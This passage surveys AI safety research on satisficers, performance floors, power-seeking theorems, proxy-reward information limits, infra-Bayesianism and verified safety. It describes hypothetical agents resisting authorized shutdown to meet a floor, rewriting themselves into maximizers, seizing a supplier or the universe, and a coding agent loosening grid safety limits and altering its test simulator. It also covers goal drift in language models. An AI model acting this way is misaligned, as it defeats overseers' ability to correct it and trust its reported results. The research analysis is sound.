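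*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could follow such instructions over many steps. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps for each task. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target. The model could raise the quantity by consuming a resource, but it could only wait when the quantity was too high. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

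When there were two independent quantities, both models sometimes let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another run, it consumed more and more of the second resource and ended 10,978 above the target, while the first was only 3 above.

The models also failed to balance two quantities that had no upper limit but gave diminishing rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent the last 90 steps of one run adding only to one of them, and ended with 1,076 of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two helped but didn't always work.

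Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer and suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity, or may have been copying their own recent actions. The second explanation fits the most extreme run better. For long stretches, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by exactly five units nearly every time it consumed the second resource, which looks more like continuing a pattern than pursuing a goal. It also wasn't maximizing its reward, because rewards fell when a quantity went too far above its target. The models received this feedback at every step, as Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. Whatever the cause, the firm in the example would have had far too many parts.

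The researchers published selected runs and their raw data but no overall failure rates, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated stock-trading task. These models generally stuck to their assigned goal better under pressure, but many were still prone to drift when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. This supports the idea that an agent's record of past actions can pull it away from its instructions. But the task was to maximize profit, so the result is only indirect evidence about target ranges.

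Pihlakas's research group, Three Laws, published an agenda in December 2025 for training models on rewards with diminishing returns or a peak at the desired level. If the reward is the sum of two quantities, a model gets the same reward for 10 units of one and none of the other as for 5 of each. If the reward is the sum of their square roots, the model gets about 4.5 for 5 of each but only about 3.2 for 10 of one, which encourages it to balance them. Unlike Heitzig's agents, a model trained this way would still be maximizing a reward, and the designers would have to set the peak at the right level.

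## Whether a threshold restrains a capable agent

A performance floor permits every policy that meets it, so how much it restrains a capable agent depends on how the agent chooses among those policies. Writers on AI safety use the word "satisficer" for at least three kinds of agent, and these can behave very differently when given the same threshold.

### Three kinds of satisficer

Suppose a firm tells its agent that it needs 90 parts. A stopping agent accepts any plan that delivers at least 90 on average. A probability maximizer picks the plan with the highest chance of delivering 90 or more. A capped maximizer ignores every part after the 90th and picks the plan with the highest average count. If U is the number of parts and τ is 90, their rules are

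$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \tau, \qquad \max P(U \ge \tau), \qquad \max \mathbb{E}[\min(U,\tau)]$$

| Plan | Result | Average | Chance of at least 90 | Average, ignoring parts above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 90% chance of 100 parts, otherwise none | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| Warehouse sale | 85 parts for certain | 85 | 0% | 85 |
| Long shot | 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million parts, otherwise none | 100 | 0.001% | 0.0009 |
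| Taking over the supplier | 99.9% chance of 100 parts, otherwise none | 99.9 | 99.9% | 89.9 |

The stopping agent might accept the ordinary order, the long shot or the takeover, and has no reason to prefer any of them. Both maximizers choose the takeover. If they can't take over the supplier, the probability maximizer places the ordinary order and the capped maximizer goes to the warehouse sale.

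Neither maximizer gains anything from having more than 90 parts, but both act to make getting 90 as certain as possible. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) gave an extreme example in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, after a commenter suggested penalizing an agent for making more than nine paperclips. He replied that such an agent might take over the universe, take every possible precaution, and build its nine paperclips just before the universe ends. Heitzig's aspiration-based agents don't have this particular incentive because they don't try to make success ever more certain.

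A performance floor alone describes an agent that stops once its results are good enough. But training an agent with a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold τ and 0 for missing it pushes the agent toward maximizing its probability of reaching τ.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is about stopping agents. His satisficer wants an average of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it should make at least as many on average as the satisficer would:

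$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent satisfices } U]$$

A satisficer that can reach its target at all can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. If planning paperclip production is hard and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own code, the rewrite may be the simplest acceptable plan. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers. Otherwise, he concludes, designers should assume that a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer unless they program in very good rules against becoming one.

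Several commenters objected that a satisficer whose current plan already meets its target has no incentive to change. They are right, and the inequality shows only that the agent has no reason to refuse. But another commenter described a case where a satisficer does have an incentive. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. She gets eight if she loses, and if she wins she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine after a win, so she expects 8.5 on average. A maximizer would turn down the nine for ten and average nine, so Sally can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

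As in the urn example, the problem disappears if Sally applies her threshold only once, to her whole strategy. She could then plan to hold out for ten without rewriting herself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would behave like a maximizer anyway. A commenter pointed out that this is true only when no other strategy meets the threshold. In Sally's case, nine is the highest possible average, so a threshold of nine requires her to maximize. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the nine paperclips.

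The argument also doesn't apply to a capped maximizer, such as an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth. A plain maximizer would give up nine certain paperclips for a tiny chance of an astronomical number. The capped agent would consider that a very bad trade, so it would refuse to become a plain maximizer. Armstrong replies that the capped agent is already a maximizer with a different utility function.

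The argument carries over to performance floors. A maximin planner meets any feasible floor, so an agent can meet its own floor by becoming such a planner or building one. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a satisficer was more likely to build a maximizer than to become one. It could create a maximizing helper to gather resources, and the helper might continue unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed.

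Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold permanently doesn't help either. Armstrong points out that an agent told never to let its expected utility fall could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, since it would then never receive bad news.

### What the definition leaves out

By 2015, Armstrong had come to think that the main problem with satisficers was that their definition, which includes only a utility function and a threshold, leaves their behavior open. A satisficer may do anything as long as it meets the threshold, although people imagine an agent that does the minimum necessary and leaves the rest of the world alone. A commenter on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) observed that if making ten paperclips and making ten paperclips while killing everyone both meet the threshold, the agent may take whichever its search finds first.

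Designers could therefore control the order of the search. Another commenter proposed that the agent consider plans in order of effort and harm, and stop at the first that passes. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would try the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. In effect, this agent solves

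$$\min_{x}\; n(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \ge \tau$$

where u(x) is how well plan x works and n(x) measures its effort and side effects. The threshold does little to keep this agent safe by itself. Most of the safety comes from n, which the designers have to get right. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post had already suspected that specifying a safe satisficer would be as hard as writing a safe utility function.

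The search order also doesn't protect anyone when the gentle plans fail. If an opponent keeps closing the curtains, the agent moves down its list. One commenter objected that a satisficer would use everything it had against an opponent who made its threshold hard to reach. Armstrong agreed that this behavior should be avoided, and wanted the threshold to depend on how easy the goal is. His ideal satisficer would not effectively resist an agent trying to lower its score, and would not have large effects on the world for small gains. This is a sensible goal, but it conflicts with a performance floor, because a designer who sets a floor wants the agent to reach τ even in the hard environments, where Armstrong's satisficer would give up.

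Armstrong's attempted design in *Creating a satisficer* (2015) still included an agent that maximizes a utility function subject to constraints, and a commenter questioned whether this maximization was safe.

### Keeping the score between two bounds

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent to which his original argument doesn't apply. This "doubly bounded satisficer" has to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer's expected utility might be above r.

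Suppose the agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility will be the number it picks. Always picking the higher number gives an average utility of two thirds, and picking at random gives one half. If the bounds on average utility are tight around one half, picking at random is acceptable and maximizing is not. If they are tight around two thirds, the agent has to maximize.

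Like the targets of Heitzig's agents, these bounds apply only to an average. An agent that always picks the lower number averages one third, so the satisficer could flip a coin to decide whether to become a maximizer or a minimizer, and its expected utility would be exactly one half. Armstrong says only that the design does not turn into a maximizer "directly", and that it isn't useful as it stands. A satisficer that can't modify itself may also prefer not to learn something, because the information could change its choices and move its average out of range.

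### Do satisficers seek power?

A satisficer might leave its own code alone and still acquire more power than its designers want. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend earlier work on perfect maximizers by proving a result that also covers satisficers. They count how many versions of a goal lead an agent to keep its options open. Turner first posted the result in 2021.

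Turner and Tadepalli's example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values the three endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Turner and Tadepalli call the six possible orders the "orbit" of the utility function. Their satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

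| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Does a maximizer survive? | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | No | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | No | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | Yes | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | Yes | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | Yes | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | Yes | 100% |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer survives two thirds of the time on average, and it is at least as likely to choose survival as death in every case.

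In general, suppose the endings that require survival contain n copies of the endings that don't, where each copy is made by swapping labels. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many versions of the goal favor survival as favor death. The number n can be very large. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, so most ways of assigning value to the final screen give a maximizer a reason to leave.

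In the Pac-Man example, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time on average whatever its threshold, because two of the three endings involve survival. With a threshold of 7, only the best ending passes, so the satisficer behaves like the maximizer. With a threshold of 0, every ending passes, so it picks one at random. An agent that tries to get the lowest utility also survives two thirds of the time on average. The theorem therefore shows that agents able to reach any ending will usually reach one that requires survival, because most endings do. It is not evidence that satisficers are as single-minded as maximizers.

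That ability is an important assumption. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A weak agent can't reach most endings, whatever its goal. For example, an early learning algorithm called DQN never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could make it leave.

The theorem also weights every version of a goal equally, but designers don't choose among them at random. A firm that rewards its agent for parts has ruled out most of those versions. The result is more relevant to a designer who might have made any of many mistakes than to one who knows what the reward favors. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their work does not prove that people will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that such theorems don't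 establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for existential risk depend on.

An agent can also fall outside the theorem if its choices depend on more than the utility of final outcomes. For example, the proof covers quantilizers only if their trusted distribution gives every option the same probability, which a distribution based on human behavior wouldn't do.

### Harsher environments require more resources

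With a performance floor, designers can create a need for resources directly by adding difficult environments to the plausible set. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. An agent has to keep a service running with a probability of at least 99 percent. It can install backups, each of which fails independently with probability p, and the service survives if at least one backup works. With n backups, the floor requires

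$$1 - p^n \ge 0.99$$

If p is 0.1, two backups are enough. If the designers also consider an environment where p is 0.5 plausible, the agent needs seven. The table gives the number of backups for other requirements and for an even harsher environment.

| Highest plausible failure rate | For 90% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |

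If the harsher environment had a probability of only 1 percent, an agent with a floor would still need seven, while an agent that needed 99 percent reliability on average would need only three.

Once the stopping agent has seven backups, it has no reason to add an eighth, but a probability maximizer does, because the eighth raises its chance of success in the harsher environment from 99.2 to 99.6 percent. If backups have no downside for the maximizer, it always has a reason to add another.

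If there is a 2 percent chance that a power cut disables every backup at once, adding more backups won't help, and the agent can meet the floor only by securing the power supply. Similarly, if in some plausible environment there is a 2 percent chance that its operators would switch the agent off, and the score counts that as a failure, then every policy that meets the floor makes shutdown less likely. An expected-utility maximizer might accept that risk if avoiding it would lower its expected utility. An agent with a floor can't, so its designers have to either count an authorized shutdown as a success or accept that the agent can't meet the floor without resisting it.

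### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that specifying a reward well enough to make a capable maximizer safe can require an enormous amount of information. Their theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass.

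Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold V†, which lies between two values. The higher value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled this way would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower value, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a highly capable agent knows the world perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues assume V̄ is close to zero and far below V₀.

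Let r\* be the true reward and r̂ the proxy that the agent maximizes. The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

where

$$D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an unrelated reward, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The term p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent trying to produce it could succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

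Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case in which 1 percent of outcomes are safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. You can picture this by giving each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000, then drawing one label to determine which outcomes are attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so under each of the 1,000 labels, the outcome with the highest proxy reward needs to be safe. For the agent to be safe 90 percent of the time, the proxy requires at least 5.5 bits of information per label, or about 5,500 in total. With a billion labels, the total is about 5.5 billion bits.

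Random behavior is much safer in this example, because Marklund and colleagues assume that most policies lead to safe outcomes even though most outcomes are unsafe. If 95 percent of policies are safe, an agent that picks one at random is safe 95 percent of the time without needing any information.

### Is the requirement really prohibitive?

The 5.5 billion bits in the toy case would fit in about 690 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent. They informally estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but not how large they are in practice.

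The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that they are unrelated to what is attainable. If rewards were independent, knowing that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether an almost identical blackout a minute later is bad too. Designers and reward models routinely rely on such similarities.

A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p_att is now the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't help much, because if all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But that is also an extreme assumption. A broad group such as "the grid runs as it did last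 year" might be attainable in nearly every environment, so p_att would be close to 1 and the required information could be small. The theorem is most worrying for designers who want unprecedented outcomes, because they may not know of any such group that contains them.

### Limiting the agent's capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than V₀ even with a poor proxy. Their limited agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

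$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

Here P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and the second term penalizes the agent for departing from P₀. Raising λ lets the agent move further from P₀ in pursuit of the proxy. However little information the designer can provide, there is a proxy and a value of λ for which the expected true reward is above V₀. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

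The theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find that proxy or that value. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, so they call for a principled limit on optimization. The two papers are compatible, but together they tell the designer only that a safe level exists, not where it is. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead keep learning what people want while it works, but their theorems cover only objectives that the designer fixes at the start.

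### Does a threshold reward escape the theorem?

The theorem still applies if the proxy is 1 for every outcome that reaches τ and 0 for the rest. It allows any number of outcomes to have the same reward, and the agent still maximizes expected reward, which is now the probability of reaching τ. The theorem also applies to a capped reward for the same reasons, so the information requirement covers both the probability maximizer and the capped maximizer.

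The stopping agent is a harder case because whether a threshold restrains it depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the agent breaks ties with a fixed list of possible results, drawn up without knowledge of what the designer wants. It takes the first acceptable result on the list, then looks for a policy that produces it. A threshold would give no protection against a stopping agent that chose this way.

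Suppose the threshold in the toy case is so low that every outcome passes. An agent that goes down a list of outcomes takes the first attainable one, which is safe only 1 percent of the time, while an agent that goes down a list of policies takes the first policy, which is safe 95 percent of the time. Both have the same threshold and proxy, but the theorem does not cover the second agent because it chooses among policies.

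A threshold can restrain a capable agent that starts with ordinary policies and stops at the first one that passes. This works only if some ordinary policy passes, and each harsher environment designers add to the plausible set can rule out more ordinary policies.

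## Who decides which environments are plausible

Each environment added to the plausible set can make the floor harder to meet, so designers have a reason to leave some out. But the floor guarantees nothing in the environments they omit. Designers can err by omitting the environment that turns out to be real, or by including so many that no useful policy meets the floor in all of them.

### How a floor falls as the set grows

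The highest feasible floor is the highest worst score that any policy can achieve. Adding environments can lower it but never raise it:

$$E \subseteq E' \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\pi}\min_{e\in E'} U(\pi,e) \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\min_{e\in E} U(\pi,e)$$

Suppose the firm in the supplier example can also choose policy N, which orders nothing and scores 0 in every environment below. The managers start with on-time deliveries and keep thinking of other things that could happen. Each row adds one environment to those above it.

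| Environment added | A (just in time) | B (modest reserve) | C (full warehouse) | N (no orders) | Highest feasible floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on time | 100 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 100, by A |
| Deliveries late | 60 | 55 | 50 | 0 | 60, by A |
| Port shuts | 0 | 40 | 45 | 0 | 45, by C |
| Warehouse floods | 55 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 30, by B |
| Parts are defective | −20 | −40 | −80 | 0 | 0, by N |

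If the managers include only the first two rows, they can promise 60, but policy A will score nothing if the port shuts. If they include every row, they can promise only 0, and only by ordering no parts. Including defective parts lowers the floor to 0 however unlikely those defects are.

Even doing nothing may not be safe. If, in some plausible environment, the firm owes a customer 10 points in compensation for failing to deliver, N would score −10 there and no policy would meet a floor of 0.

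The managers could leave out environments below some probability, but they would then need the probabilities that a floor was supposed to make unnecessary. They could also start from a best estimate and add environments progressively further from it, but the truth may be far from the estimate, as Sniedovich argued in his objection to info-gap theory.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks no list of fully described environments can be complete. Kosoy explains on the podcast AXRP that the real world is more complex than any model an agent can work with. It contains the agent itself, which can't hold a perfect model of itself, and perhaps other agents that predict what it will do. As Demski also argued, Bayesian guarantees often depend on the truth being among the possibilities the agent considers.

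Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to let an agent use incomplete descriptions of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered digit is zero, with no claim about the odd-numbered digits. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the claim. Averaging over the set would give the agent definite but baseless predictions about the odd-numbered digits. The agent instead assumes the worst about those digits and uses what it knows about the others.

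The agent has a prior over many such hypotheses and updates it as evidence comes in. If hypothesis H_i has weight w_i, the agent chooses a policy by

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i w_i \min_{e\in H_i} U(\pi,e)$$

With a single hypothesis, this is maximin. If every hypothesis contains just one environment, it is expected-utility maximization.

The firm might weight normal trade (deliveries on time or late) at 0.7, disruption (a port closure or a flood) at 0.25 and defective parts at 0.05. Policy B's value is then 0.7 × 55 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.05 × (−40), or 44. A's value is 41, C's is about 32 and N's is 0, so the firm chooses B. It doesn't have to estimate how likely a flood is compared with a port closure. But 44 is an average, not a floor, because B still loses 40 if the parts are defective.

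One reader of the posts that introduced the theory found it strange to plan for the worst case, since a person might have a fatal stroke within seconds but nobody chooses policies on that basis. Kosoy replied that the agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. Kosoy added that averaging also relies on a questionable assumption, because an agent with limited computing power would have to believe that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to believe that the world has some simple properties it can exploit.

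If the true environment fits none of the agent's hypotheses, the agent hasn't considered the real worst case. Kosoy's guarantee covers an agent that has time to learn and whose environment fits one of its hypotheses. Someone still has to supply a hypothesis that is both true and informative, because a hypothesis like "anything might happen" is true but gives the agent no useful guarantee.

### What caution cost in an experiment

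In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One lever paid 1 point 70 percent of the time, and the other paid 1 point 30 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

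The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward. Regret is the expected total over a whole run.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
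| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the huge losses that a bad prior caused, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent with a good prior. Its caution increased its regret in mostly safe worlds, where each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4. Its regret of 39.6 there means 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian agent. If we treat these medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent with the 1 percent prior when more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. Designers can't tell whether that condition holds without estimating the probability of a risky world, which the infra-Bayesian agent was meant to make unnecessary.

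Another test shows how a wide set of plausible environments can prevent learning. The chance of a reward could change every round, between 30 and 70 percent for one lever and between 40 and 80 percent for the other. The agent always chose the second lever, which guaranteed at least a 40 percent chance. It would have kept doing so no matter how often the first lever did better, because an adversary might be luring it into switching before lowering that lever's chance. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct when the agent knows only the ranges. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same lever, and that their agent so far handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change.

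### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Designers can also require evidence that a policy meets a floor before anyone uses it. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues proposed algorithms that return a solution only if there is enough confidence that it satisfies the user's constraints. They named the algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

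The user specifies a measure g, which is positive when behavior is unacceptable, and δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting such behavior. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm has to satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

A floor fits this form if g is τ minus the policy's true average score. The algorithm splits its data in two, using one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to test it. Testing on fresh data avoids the optimizer's curse, since the candidate may have looked good on the first part by luck. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

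One of the standard tools for this test is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent trials with scores between 0 and 1 and an average of Ū, it gives a lower limit on the true average:

$$\bar U - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a policy averages 0.85, the floor is 0.8 and the allowed risk of error, δ, is 5 percent. After 100 trials the lower confidence limit is 0.73, and the policy needs about 600 trials to pass. If the floor has to hold in ten environments and the overall risk stays at 5 percent, the designers can allow a 0.5 percent risk in each and need about 1,060 trials per environment, or 10,600 in all. A larger plausible set therefore requires more evidence as well as a better policy, and designers may have no trials from a rare environment such as a port closure.

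Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent confidence.

They also simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Its constraint was relative, requiring only that a new treatment not cause more low blood sugar than the existing one.

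*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of this work, notes that an algorithm can satisfy any such constraint by always returning "No Solution Found". It suggests continuing with the existing policy in that case. This is sensible when the existing policy is acceptable, as with an established medical treatment, but a new kind of AI agent may have no such policy.

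The guarantee also assumes that the data come from the conditions in which people will use the solution. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behavior that the user never considered. Some of their algorithms use statistical approximations, so the stated confidence is not exact.

### Limiting the probability of harm

Testing a dangerous action may be unacceptable, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead use theories that fit the data so far to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm. If one of the theories is right, even if nobody knows which, the highest estimate of harm from any of them is at least as high as the true probability. But a large set of theories will usually include one that predicts disaster, so the method ignores theories that are too implausible.

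It ranks theories by their probability given the data. A theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. This invented example has four theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Stays in the set if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.33 |
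| 3 | 8% | 4% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2% | 60% | 0.02 |

With α = 0.05, the set contains the first three theories and the limit on the chance of harm is 4 percent. With α = 0.01, it contains all four and the limit is 60 percent. A rule that rejected any action whose limit was above 10 percent would therefore allow this action at α = 0.05 and reject it at α = 0.01. The weighted average of the predictions is about 1.7 percent.

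The main theorem states that the true theory stays in the set at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\text{true theory})$$

where P is the prior probability, before any data. The true theory therefore has to be one of those considered, which is exactly what Kosoy doubts is possible. Designers also need to know that its prior isn't too small, without knowing which theory it is.

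Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a single reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so 95 percent confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, very low values of α made the system reject almost every action, so it had few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

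Small risks also add up. If each action has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93 percent. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. They also hope to use partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

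### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide mathematical guarantees for advanced AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

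The world model serves as the set of plausible environments. Human behavior is too complex to predict exactly, so the model can include a range of possible behaviors and the verifier can check the specification against all of them. At the most ambitious level, there is no world model and the specification has to hold in every possible world. This necessarily includes the real world, but designers can then verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. They can't verify whether a given output harms someone, because that depends on the world.

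A guarantee also weakens over time if the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the model matches the world, and would prefer them to study specific threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software but not the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in its computer.

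Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. It might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be. Software can also monitor the system during use and switch to a simpler backup if events don't match the model. These are good replies for machinery with well-understood limits. For human behavior, a model vague enough to be accurate may allow so many possibilities that no useful policy gets good enough results in all of them.

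Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict what those plans will do, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. This suggests that an AI could have such a model, but not that people could check it. The researchers acknowledge that models of human behavior may have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple led the programme at first and now advises Ammann, its current director. Its original aim was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

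In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's programme plan, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Because AI has advanced faster than expected, the programme has moved £18 million from training specialized models to building general modeling and verification tools. ARIA also canceled a planned funding call for physical applications and is now backing eight cybersecurity projects. The programme ends in late 2027.

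Software is an easier place to start because designers can specify a program's possible inputs more completely than the ways a power grid and its users might behave. But the set of environments they treat as plausible can still be too small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

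### Designer, regulator or agent

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will need to check. For a performance floor, these are τ and the plausible set, which call for different kinds of judgment. The right τ depends on what outcomes the people affected will accept. Whether a port might close is a factual question, but how unlikely an event must be before designers can ignore it depends partly on how bad it would be.

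Designers know the system best, but they also have the strongest incentive to choose a convenient set of environments. A developer who wants to advertise a floor of 60 for the firm's ordering agent can simply end the list after late deliveries. Thomas and colleagues would let the user define unacceptable behavior and make the designer responsible for an algorithm that avoids it. A doctor can recognize dangerously low blood sugar without knowing how the algorithm works, but may not know which unusual conditions the algorithm will face.

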